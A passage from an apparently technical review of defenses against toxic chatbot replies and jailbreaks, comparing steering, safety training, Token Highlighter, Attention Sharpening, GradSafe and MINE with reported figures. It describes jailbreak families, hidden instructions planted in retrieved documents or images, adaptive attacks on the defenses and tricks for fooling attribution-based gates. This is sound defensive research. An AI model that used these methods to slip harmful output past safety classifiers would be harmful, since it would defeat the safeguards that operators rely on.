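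| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 33 |
| More training on non-toxic web pages | 36.0% | 31 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60 |
| DExperts without the expert | 19.1% | 52 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32 |

DExperts removed the most toxicity and kept the text much more fluent than GeDi did. Human raters saw a smaller difference, judging DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, probably because most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless anyway. The extra models were trained on comments from a competition run by Jigsaw, which built Perspective API, so the steering and the measurement may miss some of the same kinds of toxicity.

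DExperts cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by 75%. In Mehrabi and colleagues' GPT-2 test, one round of masking cut toxic continuations by 31%. Both tests used Perspective API to score toxicity, but the results aren't directly comparable. Mehrabi and colleagues used toxic prompts as well as harmless ones and counted single continuations, while the DExperts test counted a prompt as toxic if any of 25 continuations was toxic. DExperts probably removed more toxicity, since its measure was stricter. One likely reason is that it acts on every token, while the masking defense acted only on text that Toxic-bert flagged.

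The extra models can be small and quick to train. Versions built on GPT-2 Small reduced toxicity just as much, though the text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 38. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to match GeDi's toxicity scores. The method also worked on a GPT-3 model through an interface that returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so the operator doesn't need the main model's weights. An interface that returns only finished text would not be enough.

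### Steering DialoGPT away from personal attacks

DExperts continues prompts, but a good continuation isn't necessarily a good reply to a person. In *Nice Try, Kiddo*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) worked with DialoGPT's replies to Twitter posts. They wanted fewer replies that attacked the poster, including condescending ones with no offensive words.

Their method uses lists of phrases three to five words long. Phrases such as "you're a troll" are much more common in replies that attack someone, while phrases such as "thank you for" are much more common in other replies. As DialoGPT generates a reply, the method averages the embeddings of the five latest tokens and measures how similar the average is to each list. If the average is closer to the attack phrases, the method tries another of ten candidate tokens. If all ten fail, it deletes the previous token and tries again from there,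 at most five times per reply. Only 13% of the operations were retries or deletions, and a reply took less than a second.

Sheng and colleagues compared the phrase method with PPLM, with further training on tweets about working from home, and with a string of gibberish placed before each post. They found the string with the kind of search that attackers use to find universal triggers, but aimed it at reducing attacks in the replies. The phrase method worked best of the four. The paper charts the reductions without giving percentages, but a classifier's labels on about 14,500 replies per method and human labels on 400 showed similar trends.

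The replies also stayed about as good as before. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave them 4.4 for coherence, compared with 4.3 for plain DialoGPT and 3.8 for PPLM. For relevance, plain DialoGPT averaged 3.1. The published average for the new replies is 4.1, but this looks like a misprint, because the scores for the four topics (3.2, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.1) average 3.3.

The method accepts the first five tokens of each reply without checking them, so DialoGPT could finish a reply like "You're an idiot" before the check begins. A reply can also contain a listed phrase once the method reaches its limit on stepping back, which may be why one of the published examples still includes "you're a troll".

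Phrase similarity also doesn't detect when DialoGPT agrees with something offensive. In one example, the method replaced an attack on a supporter of Black Lives Matter with "This is so true." That is a friendly answer to this post, but it would be a bad answer to a racist one.

### Steering the model's internal state

Newer methods mostly change the hidden state, the long list of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, describe the standard version. The developer runs toxic and non-toxic examples through the model and averages the hidden states for each group. The difference between the averages is a steering vector, v, which points from toxic toward non-toxic text. While the model writes, the method adds this vector to the hidden state:

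h → h + αv

This method needs no retraining and takes very little computing time, but the operator must be able to change the model's hidden states, which rules out most rented models. It can also make the text worse. In the tests in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the benefit of increasing the strength α leveled off, while perplexity and repetition rose sharply past a certain point.

Some methods limit the damage from steering by applying it only when the text so far looks toxic. CAST switches the steering fully on or off, while DSAS adjusts its strength using a small classifier applied to the hidden state. Like the gate in the masking defense, these methods are meant to leave harmless replies alone, but they run their check at each token instead of on a complete draft.

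GAPS also selects which numbers in the hidden state to change. It first discards those that don't reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic examples. Then, at each token, it changes a remaining number only if its current value is more typical of toxic text. Suppose one number averages 2 in toxic examples and 0 in non-toxic ones, with the same spread in both, so the dividing line is 1. GAPS leaves a value of 0.4 unchanged. If the value is 1.7 and α is 0.5, GAPS adds 0.5 × (0 − 2), which lowers it to 0.7.

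On Gemma-3, a model with 4 billion parameters, DSAS reduced toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding GAPS reduced them to 0.48% under the same limit on lost ability. Combining GAPS with CAST reduced them to 2.14%. In that case, the probability the model gave to correct answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 0.586 to 0.569, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text didn't get worse.

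*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) computes the steering vector with a technique from control engineering. It reports that this made toxic text up to 8.2 times rarer on Gemma2-2B and 8.1 times rarer on Llama3-8B, as measured by both a toxicity classifier and a language model judge.

These figures show that steering can remove most of the toxicity a classifier detects. They are weaker evidence about conversations, because Fereidouni and colleagues had the models continue prompts and measured side effects on Wikipedia sentences and exam questions. A steered chatbot might become vague or overly cheerful when a user brings up something painful, and neither test would detect that.

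### Training the chatbot to respond safely

The simplest kind of safety training removes toxic examples from the training data. When Xu and colleagues did this for a small chatbot, a classifier flagged 5.8% of its replies to Reddit conversations, down from 15.9%. But this method leaves the chatbot with no examples of how to answer a hostile message.

One alternative is "baked-in" safety, which keeps the hostile message in the training data but replaces the reply. A classifier checks the data, and wherever it flags the last message or the reply to it, a canned response is substituted for the original reply. The chatbot trained on this data learns to give canned responses by itself, so it doesn't need a separate safety filter.

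A safety weight controls how often these altered examples appear in the chatbot's training. The next table covers BlenderBot's replies to Reddit conversations when the canned response was an apology for not knowing what to say. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming the classifier never flags the apology.

| Safety weight | Replies flagged as toxic | Canned replies | Flagged share of the other replies |
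| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety training | 10.0% | none | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 17.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 50.4% | 3.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.4% | 83.4% | 2.4% |

At the highest weight, the classifier flagged almost nothing, but the chatbot gave a real answer only about one time in six. Those answers were also safer than before, perhaps partly because the chatbot apologized in the riskiest conversations and answered the easier ones. On polite crowdworker chat, canned replies rose only from 0.2% to 2.3%, so the training mostly affected conversations like those on Reddit.

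Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to goad several of their chatbots into unsafe replies. They collected 5,784 conversations and found that workers succeeded more often when told to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing. The researchers used most of these conversations to train a better gate and kept 180 for testing. Separately, people compared each version's ordinary chats with plain BlenderBot's and said which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time.

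| Version of BlenderBot | Safe replies when goaded | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 55.0% | (comparison) |
| Baked-in changes of subject | 75.6% | 46% |
| Gate with the standard Safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Gate also trained on goading | 94.4% | 47% |

None of these preferences differs significantly from an even split. But the chats hardly tested the safety measures, because the baked-in version never changed the subject and the best gate did so in only 0.3% of its replies. We can conclude that the safety measures did little harm to friendly conversations, but not that people enjoy talking to a chatbot that keeps changing the subject. The version that learned to apologize did significantly worse, with only 40% preferring it.

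In this test, a gate was safer than training the chatbot itself to be safe, and developers can update a gate without retraining the chatbot. The advantage of training is that someone who downloads the chatbot can't simply switch the safety measure off.

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of keeping real answers. Blocking a list of offensive words during decoding lowered the share of replies flagged on Reddit conversations only from 10.0% to 9.1%, or to 7.9% with a longer list, because the chatbot still wrote unsafe replies using permitted words. Training a smaller chatbot to write in a "calm" style lowered the share from 16.1% to 3.8%. But when people goaded the calm chatbot, 60.0% of its replies were safe, no better than the 62.2% for a comparable chatbot without the style.

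### Teaching real answers instead of canned ones

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) updates the baked-in idea for companies that adapt a large language model to their own conversations. The training data may contain toxic exchanges, either by accident or because an attacker put them there. As in the earlier method, a classifier finds the suspicious exchanges and the developer replaces the replies. But the replacement can come from a safety-trained language model, which writes a polite answer to the particular message. After ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected data, a second stage, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot to favor the new answer over the original toxic one.

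The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on data in which 30% of the exchanges were offensive. The chatbot then gave toxic replies to 50.8% of toxic messages. Optimus with specially written answers lowered the rate to 1.2%, compared with 8.8% for a chatbot trained on clean data. Canned answers lowered the rate to 0.2%, but the written answers scored higher on an automatic measure of how well a reply fits the message, 0.624 to 0.598. The true toxicity rates are probably higher, because the classifier that measured them detects only about 60% of toxic replies.

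Optimus can also work with a poor classifier, but it isn't reliable with every classifier. Another experiment used subtler problems, including replies that agree with a toxic message, which a gate that reads only the reply will often miss. When Perspective API chose the exchanges to correct, toxic agreement fell to about 3%. But 15.4% of replies to toxic messages were still toxic when OpenAI's moderation service chose the offensive exchanges and the replacements were specially written.

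Most of the extra work Optimus requires comes before anyone uses the chatbot. In one experiment, training on two high-end graphics cards took 2.49 hours with Optimus and 1.22 hours without it. Writing the replacement answers took additional time. Perplexity on ordinary conversations also rose from 5.31 to 6.22 in the experiment with offensive data. Cheruvu and colleagues designed the method to stop a chatbot from learning toxicity during fine-tuning, not to remove toxicity the original model had already learned.

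### When masking is the better choice

Masking suits an operator who can't retrain the chatbot and wants to leave most replies unchanged. DExperts doesn't retrain the chatbot either, but it alters the probabilities used to generate every reply, including the great majority that were already fine.

Masking also gives a visible reason for each change. An operator can read in a log that the defense masked "burned" because LERG connected it with "idiot". If the defense keeps masking "gay", the operator can see that the gate has a problem and correct it. DExperts can show which words it made less likely in the reply, but not which words in the user's message led to them. Activation steering changes many numbers that have no obvious meaning, and a retrained chatbot keeps no record of why it gave a particular answer. The logged reason for masking a word can still be wrong when the attribution scores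 are misleading.

Masking works poorly when the provocation is spread over several turns, or when the word that triggered the insult is also the point of the message. Steering works better in these cases because it changes the reply without altering the conversation. For a chatbot that tends to agree with offensive messages, training on better answers seems more promising than masking or steering, since it can teach the chatbot what to say instead.

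Neither DExperts nor LERG is clearly faster. DExperts runs each of its two extra models once per token, which adds 40 runs for a 20-token reply. LERG needs far more runs than that, but only for flagged replies, so its average over all replies can be lower.

An operator could also combine the two approaches by keeping the gate and replacing the masking step. When the gate flags a draft, the chatbot would write another one with DExperts or activation steering switched on, using the complete message, including the part about the user's dog dying. Unflagged replies would stay as they are. Mehrabi and colleagues compared their defense only with the non sequitur reply and trigger masking, so their results don't show whether masking would do better than this combination.

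## Does suppressing the responsible tokens work in current assistants?

In the most detailed test so far, weakening a quarter of the tokens in each message cut the success rate of attacks on an assistant from 73% to 14%. The assistant was a small open model from 2023, and the result depended heavily on one setting. Later studies tested newer open models with up to 70 billion parameters, but not the large commercial assistants.

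### From insults to harmful requests

Developers now train assistants to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with credit card fraud. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, which wrap such a request in other text to make the assistant comply. So the later defenses mostly look for the tokens that make a model agree to help, rather than those that draw out an insult, as the two-layer defense did.

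The goal is also different. Mehrabi and colleagues wanted a polite reply that still answered the user, but the right reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer. A confused or irrelevant reply counts as a success for the defense, so a low rate doesn't show that the conversation could have continued. These results are evidence about whether suppressing a few tokens can change a model's behavior, but not about how often it would prevent a rude reply to small talk.

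### How Token Highlighter works

Jailbroken assistants often begin their answers with a phrase like "Sure, here is". Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, use this habit to find the responsible tokens before the assistant has written anything. They take a fixed agreeing phrase, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", and compute how likely the assistant is to say it in answer to the user's message:

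affirmation loss = −log p(agreeing phrase | message)

A low loss means that the assistant is inclined to comply. The defense then computes the gradient of this loss with respect to each token's embedding, xᵢ. The length of the gradient is the token's influence:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log p(agreeing phrase | message)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ

The defense selects the most influential fraction α of tokens and multiplies their embeddings by a number β between 0 and 1. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.3, it would shrink the embeddings of 10 tokens in a 40-token message to 30% of their original length. The assistant then answers the altered message. The choice of agreeing phrase hardly matters, since two others gave almost the same attack success rates.

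Hu and colleagues call the shrinking soft removal. Unlike "masking" in the 2022 paper, it is precisely defined for a model that has no mask token. Unlike deletion, it also leaves some of the word in place. If the defense shrinks "died" in "My dog died this morning", the assistant may still recognize that the dog is dead.

Soft removal shrinks a token's embedding, but models like LLaMA-2 rescale each token's vector to a standard length before the first attention layer, which cancels most of the shrinking there. The shrinking still weakens the token because the model also carries the unscaled vector forward and adds each layer's output to it. A shrunken embedding makes up less of that sum, so the word's original meaning fades faster as the layers add information from the rest of the message.

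Token Highlighter's influence score is a length, so it is never negative. Any word that strongly affects agreement gets a high score, whether it makes agreement more or less likely, so Token Highlighter may shrink a word that would have prompted a refusal. LERG's scores don't have this weakness, because they are negative for words that made the reply less likely.

A small example with made-up numbers shows the difference. Suppose a token's embedding is (1, 2) and its gradient is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Shrinking the embedding to 30% changes the log-probability of the agreeing phrase by roughly

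−0.7 × (1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8) = −1.54

so the assistant becomes less likely to agree. If the gradient were (−0.6, −0.8), its length would still be 1, but the same shrinking would raise the log-probability by about 1.54. A signed score based on this calculation would distinguish the two cases, although such estimates become less accurate as the change gets larger.

### How many attacks it stopped

Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and disguised each with six kinds of jailbreak. They tested two 7-billion-parameter assistants, Vicuna and LLaMA-2-Chat, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. For comparison, they also shrank randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the attack success rates for Vicuna.

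| Type of attack | No defense | Random tokens | Token Highlighter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish added by an automated search | 87% | 49% | 14% |
| Fluent text found by an automated search | 89% | 72% | 1% |
| Rewriting by another language model (two methods) | 48% and 63% | 50% and 55% | 27% and 38% |
| Many invented conversations before the request | 66% | 29% | 0% |
| A handwritten role-play template | 85% | 75% | 5% |
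| **Average of all six** | **73.0%** | **55.0%** | **14.2%** |

The comparison with random tokens is the best evidence in these papers that attribution helps. Shrinking random tokens achieved about 30% of the reduction, and choosing tokens by influence accounted for the rest. Mehrabi and colleagues did not make this comparison.

The defense was weakest when another language model had rewritten the request. These attacks put the harmful request in a story or a role-play, so they may not depend on any small group of tokens. Mehrabi and colleagues had expected the same difficulty with toxic replies that have no clear trigger.

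LLaMA-2-Chat was harder to attack even without a defense, and the choice of tokens mattered much less. Token Highlighter cut the attack success rate from 11.5% to 1.8%, while suppressing random tokens cut it to 3.0%. That is 11 versus 18 successes in 600 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance.

### The cost to harmless requests

Token Highlighter has no gate, so it alters every message, including harmless ones. Hu and colleagues measured how this affects answer quality with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested assistant won. Vicuna's win rate fell from 77.2% to 69.8%. LLaMA-2-Chat's fell from 76.3% to 74.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

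Shrinking random tokens hurt Vicuna's performance less, leaving a win rate of 74.3%. That makes sense if the tokens that most affect agreement are also important for understanding a normal request. In harmless messages, the defense mostly picked out words like "How" and "Please" and punctuation such as the question mark. If a user asks how to make apple juice, losing the question mark probably wouldn't matter, but losing "How" could make the question vaguer.

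The balance between safety and usefulness changes sharply with β. For Vicuna, Hu and colleagues report:

| Share of tokens shrunk (α) | Remaining length (β) | Attack success rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 59.7% | 77.2% |
| 25% | 0.4 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| **25%** | **0.3** | **14.2%** | **69.8%** |
| 50% | 0.3 | 8.0% | 58.8% |
| 75% | 0.3 | 9.7% | 46.4% |

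Moving β from 0.3 to 0.4 more than tripled the attack success rate. Hu and colleagues chose 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for LLaMA-2-Chat to balance the two measures, and they don't mention using a separate set of attacks to choose these values. The 14.2% may therefore be somewhat optimistic for attacks that the operator hasn't seen. An operator would also have to retune β for every new model.

Other defenses made different trade-offs. One that summarizes the message many times and combines the assistant's answers had a slightly lower attack success rate on Vicuna, 13.2%, but its win rate was only 30.1%. Gradient Cuff, an earlier detector from the same researchers, kept a win rate of 73.8% but let 40.8% of attacks through. (The paper's running text gives 24.3%, but the results for the six attacks average 40.8%.)

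Token Highlighter stopped more attacks when Vicuna's instructions also included a reminder to behave responsibly. With β = 0.3, the combination reduced the attack success rate to 2.3%, but the win rate fell to 53.6%.

### One gradient pass instead of thousands of runs

Token Highlighter needs one forward and one backward pass through the assistant to score every token in the message, while LERG usually needs thousands of runs. Token Highlighter is likely to use less compute per reply even when LERG's compute is averaged over all replies, including those the gate doesn't flag.

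The gradient method is faster because it measures less. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to an embedding, while soft removal takes away half or more of the embedding. When either of two words is enough to cause the reply, LERG can at least test the effect of removing both, but a single gradient gives no information about that.

Token Highlighter also needs the assistant's weights, and the operator has to be able to change the embeddings, whereas LERG needs only probabilities.

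### An attacker who knows the defense

Hu and colleagues also tested their defense against two attacks adapted to it. The first, the automated search for gibberish, applied Token Highlighter to the candidate messages at each step and kept the one that worked best against the defended model. This raised the attack success rate on Vicuna from 14% to roughly 24%. In the second, another language model repeatedly rewrote the request after seeing the defended assistant's answers, which raised the rate from 38% to 42%. On LLaMA-2-Chat, the increases were 2 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

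Hu and colleagues call these increases minor, and the gibberish attack's success rate stayed far below the 87% it had reached without a defense. But the attack succeeded about 70% more often than it had before the attacker took the defense into account. If this test also used 100 requests, the true increase could be anywhere from zero to about 21 percentage points.

### The same defense on newer models

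In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) used Token Highlighter as a baseline on four newer assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected only jailbreaks that had succeeded without a defense, so the undefended attack success rate is 100% by design.

| Assistant | Attacks that still succeeded | Win rate without defense | Win rate with Token Highlighter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
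| Mistral-7B | 76% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| **Average** | **48%** | **83.2%** | **82.9%** |

The 48% average isn't comparable to the 14.2% on Vicuna because the newer test excluded failed attacks, used a different classifier to judge the answers, and set β to 0.5. The researchers chose that value to bring Token Highlighter's attack success rate close to that of their new defense, not to make Token Highlighter as effective as possible. On Vicuna, β = 0.5 left the attack success rate at about 82% of its original level. So at this mild setting, Token Highlighter may have worked better on the newer models, and it barely reduced their win rate.

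A stronger setting would probably stop more attacks. In a separate experiment with the gibberish attack, lower values of β reduced the attack success rate on all four models, but the study doesn't include the win rates for those values. The same three researchers wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent test.

### Changing the attention weights

The 2025 paper also proposes that jailbreaks work by shifting the assistant's attention from the harmful request to the text around it. The shift grows as an attack improves. Hu and colleagues measured this by dividing the attention on the request when the text is added by the attention on the request when it is sent alone. During the gibberish attack on Gemma-2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3.

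Added text always takes some attention away from the request, because attention weights add up to 1. But the added text was 60 tokens long throughout the search, so its length can't explain the further fall in attention from 0.8 to 0.3. Token Highlighter reduced this fall, and stronger settings restored more attention and stopped more attacks. This is only a correlation, and the lost attention could be a side effect of whatever makes the attack work.

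Their new defense, Attention Sharpening, divides the scores that determine attention by a number T below 1 before the softmax function turns them into weights. It doesn't select any tokens. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, they normally get 73% and 27% of the attention they share. With T = 0.4, the scores differ by 2.5 and the split becomes 92% and 8%. The total attention on the user's message stays the same.

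Sharpening can help by concentrating attention on the harmful request, which makes the assistant refuse. But it could instead concentrate attention on the attacker's added text. Hu and colleagues argue that this also defeats the attack, because the assistant then misses what the attacker wanted. Missing the request might be acceptable in a jailbreak, but in an ordinary conversation the assistant would be ignoring part of what the user asked.

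On the newer models, Attention Sharpening let 51% of the attacks succeed and had an average win rate of 80.7%. Both results are slightly worse than Token Highlighter's, but Attention Sharpening needs no gradients or additional passes. When the researchers repeated the gibberish search against the defended models, it succeeded 34% of the time with T = 0.4 and 23% with T = 0.2, compared with 42% without the defense. Most of the improvement came from the more vulnerable models. The rate fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama-3.1.

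### Masking parts of an image

Assistants that accept images turn each picture into a sequence of tokens, and an attacker can alter the pixels slightly to make the assistant follow hidden instructions. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) masked short runs of image tokens by replacing them with zeros. Masking most runs had no effect on the attack, but masking a few made it fail.

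Their defense, Gradient Token Masking, finds these tokens with one forward and one backward pass. It can't simply ask which tokens affected the first word of the answer. If the normal answer and the attacker's answer both begin with "I", that word's probability gives little information about the attack. Zhang and colleagues use the model's last hidden state before the first word, h₁, and score each image token eⱼ by how strongly it affects the length of that vector:

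score(eⱼ) = ‖∇ ‖h₁‖ ‖, with the outer gradient taken with respect to eⱼ

The defense sets the highest-scoring 5% of image tokens to zero before generating the answer. The researchers prove that these scores rank tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the attacker's full target answer. The proof assumes that the model behaves almost linearly near the image, which may not hold for larger changes to the pixels.

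On three models, the defense reduced the average success rate of one family of attacks from 90.5–99.6% to 0–1.6%. It was less reliable when the normal and the attacker's answers began with the same token, which was the case that had motivated the new score. There, 24.6% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 30.9% using a score based on the output probability. When the first tokens differed, 0.9% succeeded with either score.

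The defense had almost no effect on a general test of image understanding, and an answer took 3.50 seconds instead of 3.28. Images seem well suited to this approach because neighboring parts of a picture often contain similar information, while a short message has less redundancy. Zhang and colleagues left testing against attackers who know about the defense for future work.

### Using gradients to detect harmful messages

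GradSafe, a detector from 2024, uses gradients to classify the whole message instead of its individual tokens. It pairs the message with the reply "Sure" and computes how training on that pair would change the model's weights. If the change resembles the changes for known harmful messages, GradSafe flags the message. It compares only the groups of weights whose gradients reliably differ between harmful and harmless examples.

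*Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, by Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, adds a second comparison, with the reply "Sorry", and flags a message only if both comparisons exceed their thresholds. It then forces the assistant's reply to a flagged message to begin with words like "Sorry, I can't", and the model continues from there. This guarantees only the first words of the answer.

The method needs only 20 example messages and delays the first word of a reply by 13 to 18 milliseconds. The paper's summary reports 52% fewer false alarms than GradSafe, but this holds for only one of its datasets. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, false alarms fell from 7.1% to 3.3%, while the attack success rate rose from 5% to 9%. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, false alarms rose from 1.6% to 2.5%, and the attack success rate fell from 33.6% to 27.3%. The paper reports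 no test against an attacker who adapts to the method.

Most flagged messages would be harmless if attacks were rare, as with the gate in the two-layer defense. Here, each false alarm gives the user a refusal, which is more disruptive than a reply based on a slightly weakened message.

### Removing text that doesn't fit the question

Some assistants look up documents before answering, and an attacker can hide instructions in those documents. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) removes such instructions by keeping only the passages that best fit the user's question, without trying to recognize an attack. This isn't attribution, because the method never examines what caused the assistant's output.

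MINE splits the documents into short passages, usually a sentence or two, and computes an embedding for each. It then looks for a group of passages that is close to the question and whose members resemble each other:

score = −½ log(1 − s²) − 0.4 × variance

Here s is the similarity between the question and the group's average embedding, and the variance measures how far the passages are from that average. The first term estimates mutual information, meaning how much the passages and the question reveal about each other, but under the paper's assumptions it depends only on s. Checking every group would take too long, so the method gives each passage a weight, adjusts the weights in 20 steps to raise the score, and keeps the passages with the highest weights, 5 from short texts and 40 from long ones.

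With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, MINE reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 70.5% to 0.6% on short texts and from 75.5% to 0.4% on texts of about 4,000 words. When there was no attack, MINE barely affected the assistant's accuracy, which on short texts was 92.2% with the defense and 92.5% without it.

Phan and colleagues then used full knowledge of the method to design an attack that hid instructions in two passages on the document's topic, one near each end. The attack success rate rose to 4.8% on short texts and 23.2% on long ones, where accuracy also fell to 65.1%. Long texts are probably more vulnerable because the method keeps 40 passages, which gives a disguised instruction more chances to be kept.

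MINE wouldn't help with toxicity triggers in the user's own message. In "My brother burned the toast again", the word "burned" is relevant, and there is no separate question to compare it with. The method could remove abusive text from a document the assistant has looked up, but only if that text was off topic.

### Comparing the defenses

| Defense | What it scores | What it suppresses | Gate first? | Cost on harmless requests |
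| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-layer defense | Tokens in the reply, then tokens in the message | The highest-scoring message tokens | Yes, on the draft reply | None unless the gate gives a false alarm |
| Token Highlighter | Each message token's influence on agreement | The top 25%, by shrinking their embeddings | No | Win rate down 7.4 points on Vicuna and 1.6 on LLaMA-2-Chat |
| Attention Sharpening | Nothing | Weaker attention weights across the message | No | Average win rate down 2.4 points |
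| Gradient Token Masking | Each image token's effect on the hidden state | The top 5%, by setting them to zero | No | Almost no change in image understanding; about 7% more time |
| Gradient-controlled decoding | The whole message | No tokens; it forces the reply to begin with a refusal | The score acts as the gate | Refuses 2.5% to 3.3% of harmless requests |
| MINE | How well passages fit the question and each other | All but the best 5 or 40 passages | No | Accuracy down 0.3 points on short texts |

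Parts of Token Highlighter could make the two-layer defense faster and less destructive. When the gate flags a reply containing "idiot", the operator could compute the gradient of that word's log-probability with respect to each token in the user's message. This would take one forward and one backward pass instead of LERG's many runs. The operator could then shrink the embedding of "burned" instead of masking the word, and leave messages unchanged unless the gate flagged the reply. A signed score would be important, because otherwise the defense might weaken a word that was making the insult less likely. None of these studies tested this combination, so it's unclear whether a partly weakened trigger would still produce the insult.

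## How well does the defense hold against an attacker who knows it?

Mehrabi and colleagues ran no adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to beat it, and no one else seems to have run one. Their UAT and UAT-LM searches targeted an undefended model, and their UTSC attacks chose among ten candidate messages without checking how the defended chatbot would answer. Each conversation also contained only one attack, so the attacker couldn't learn from a failure and try again.

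The researchers varied the toxicity classifier that the attacker used to choose messages, and they wrote some attacks by hand. Those experiments test transfer, meaning whether the defense also works on somewhat different attacks. They don't test the defense against someone who looks for its weak points.

### What an attacker could gain

An attacker who wants the chatbot to insult someone must get an offensive reply past the gate. The attacker could also try to spoil the conversation by making the defense mask most of a message or use a lot of computing time.

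Bad masks still help an attacker who wants an insult, because every failed mask leads to another draft, and every draft is another chance for the gate to make a mistake. Suppose an attack is so strong that every draft is offensive. Suppose also that the gate catches 65% of offensive replies, which was Toxic-bert's recall in the tests by Si and colleagues. If the gate's mistakes are independent, the chance that an offensive reply gets out within k drafts is

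1 − 0.65ᵏ

The chance that at least one toxic draft gets past the gate is 35% for one draft, 73% for three and 88% for five. For a chatbot that gives a canned change of subject after the first flagged draft, the chance stays at 35%, so in this worst case the two-layer defense is less safe. The real difference is probably smaller, since a gate that catches one draft will often catch a similar one. But an attacker who studies the gate can aim for the kinds of reply it misses, and then it will catch fewer than 65%.

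### The gate

The gate relies on offensive replies getting high toxicity scores. An attacker would therefore try to elicit veiled insults or agreement with an offensive message, because the gate can miss both.

The defender's best answer is to use several gates and reject a draft if any of them flags it. This helps only if the classifiers make different mistakes. Perspective API would add little to Toxic-bert, because the two nearly always agreed in the tests by Si and colleagues. The Safety classifier agreed with Perspective API on only 79% of the sentences, but it caught only about a quarter of the toxic ones. It would be a useful second gate if it caught some that Toxic-bert missed, but Si and colleagues don't report whether it did. A classifier that reads the user's message together with the reply seems more promising, since it could detect when the reply agrees with an insult.

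Extra gates also produce extra false alarms. Two gates that each flag 1% of harmless replies could together flag up to 2%.

### Finding the toxic word in the reply

The L1 step assumes that some word in the reply makes it toxic, a limitation that Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge. If the reply is sarcastic, LERG may look for the cause of a word that isn't responsible for the toxicity. A defender could pass LERG several high-scoring words instead of one, at the risk of masking more harmless words.

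Attackers can also manipulate attribution scores. Some methods require changing the model, but others require changing only the text, which is all an ordinary user can change.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, changed the model. They trained a small extra network, called a Facade model, to give every label the same probability while having large gradients for words of their choice. They then added its output to that of the original classifier:

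merged(label | text) = original(label | text) + facade(label | text)

Adding the same amount to every label doesn't change which label ranks highest, so the merged sentiment classifier made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. But the Facade model largely determined the merged classifier's gradients. The table shows how often the first word of a sentence got the highest score when the researchers chose it as the decoy. For the last column, they also retrained the original classifier to have small gradients.

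| Attribution method | Original classifier | Merged classifier | Merged after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradients | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the text | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

Integrated gradients resisted the attack best because it gives the same scores for any two models that produce the same output for every input, whatever their internal structure. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the first word ranked highest in only 5.6% of cases even with the retraining.

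This is fairly good news for the two-layer defense, which scores the reply with integrated gradients. The attack also requires giving the defender an altered copy of Toxic-bert, for example by uploading one to a site that hosts models. The defender can guard against that by getting the classifier from its developer and checking that the file is unchanged. Token Highlighter uses plain gradients, so a tampered model might mislead it more easily. However, Wang and colleagues tested only BERT-based models, not chat assistants.

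Other attacks change only the text. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) replaced words with near-synonyms and kept the replacements that changed the attribution scores most without changing the classifier's label. In one news item, the correlation between the old and new integrated-gradients scores fell to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence in the label fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. The replacements were not always synonyms, and one changed "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton". Altered texts made for one model also worked on others, so the attacker doesn't need access to the defender's classifier.

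An attacker would find this hard to use against the L1 step, because that step examines the chatbot's reply, which the user can influence but can't choose word by word.

Defenders can make gradient scores more stable with SmoothGrad, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as an approximate remedy for small changes to the input. The table shows that it doesn't protect against a tampered model. Defenders can also train the classifier so that its output changes more smoothly. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), earlier ways of doing this could make the model less accurate or were hard to use on large models. The paper proposes changing the training process instead, but a defender who downloads a finished classifier would have to retrain it to benefit.

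### Finding the cause in the user's message

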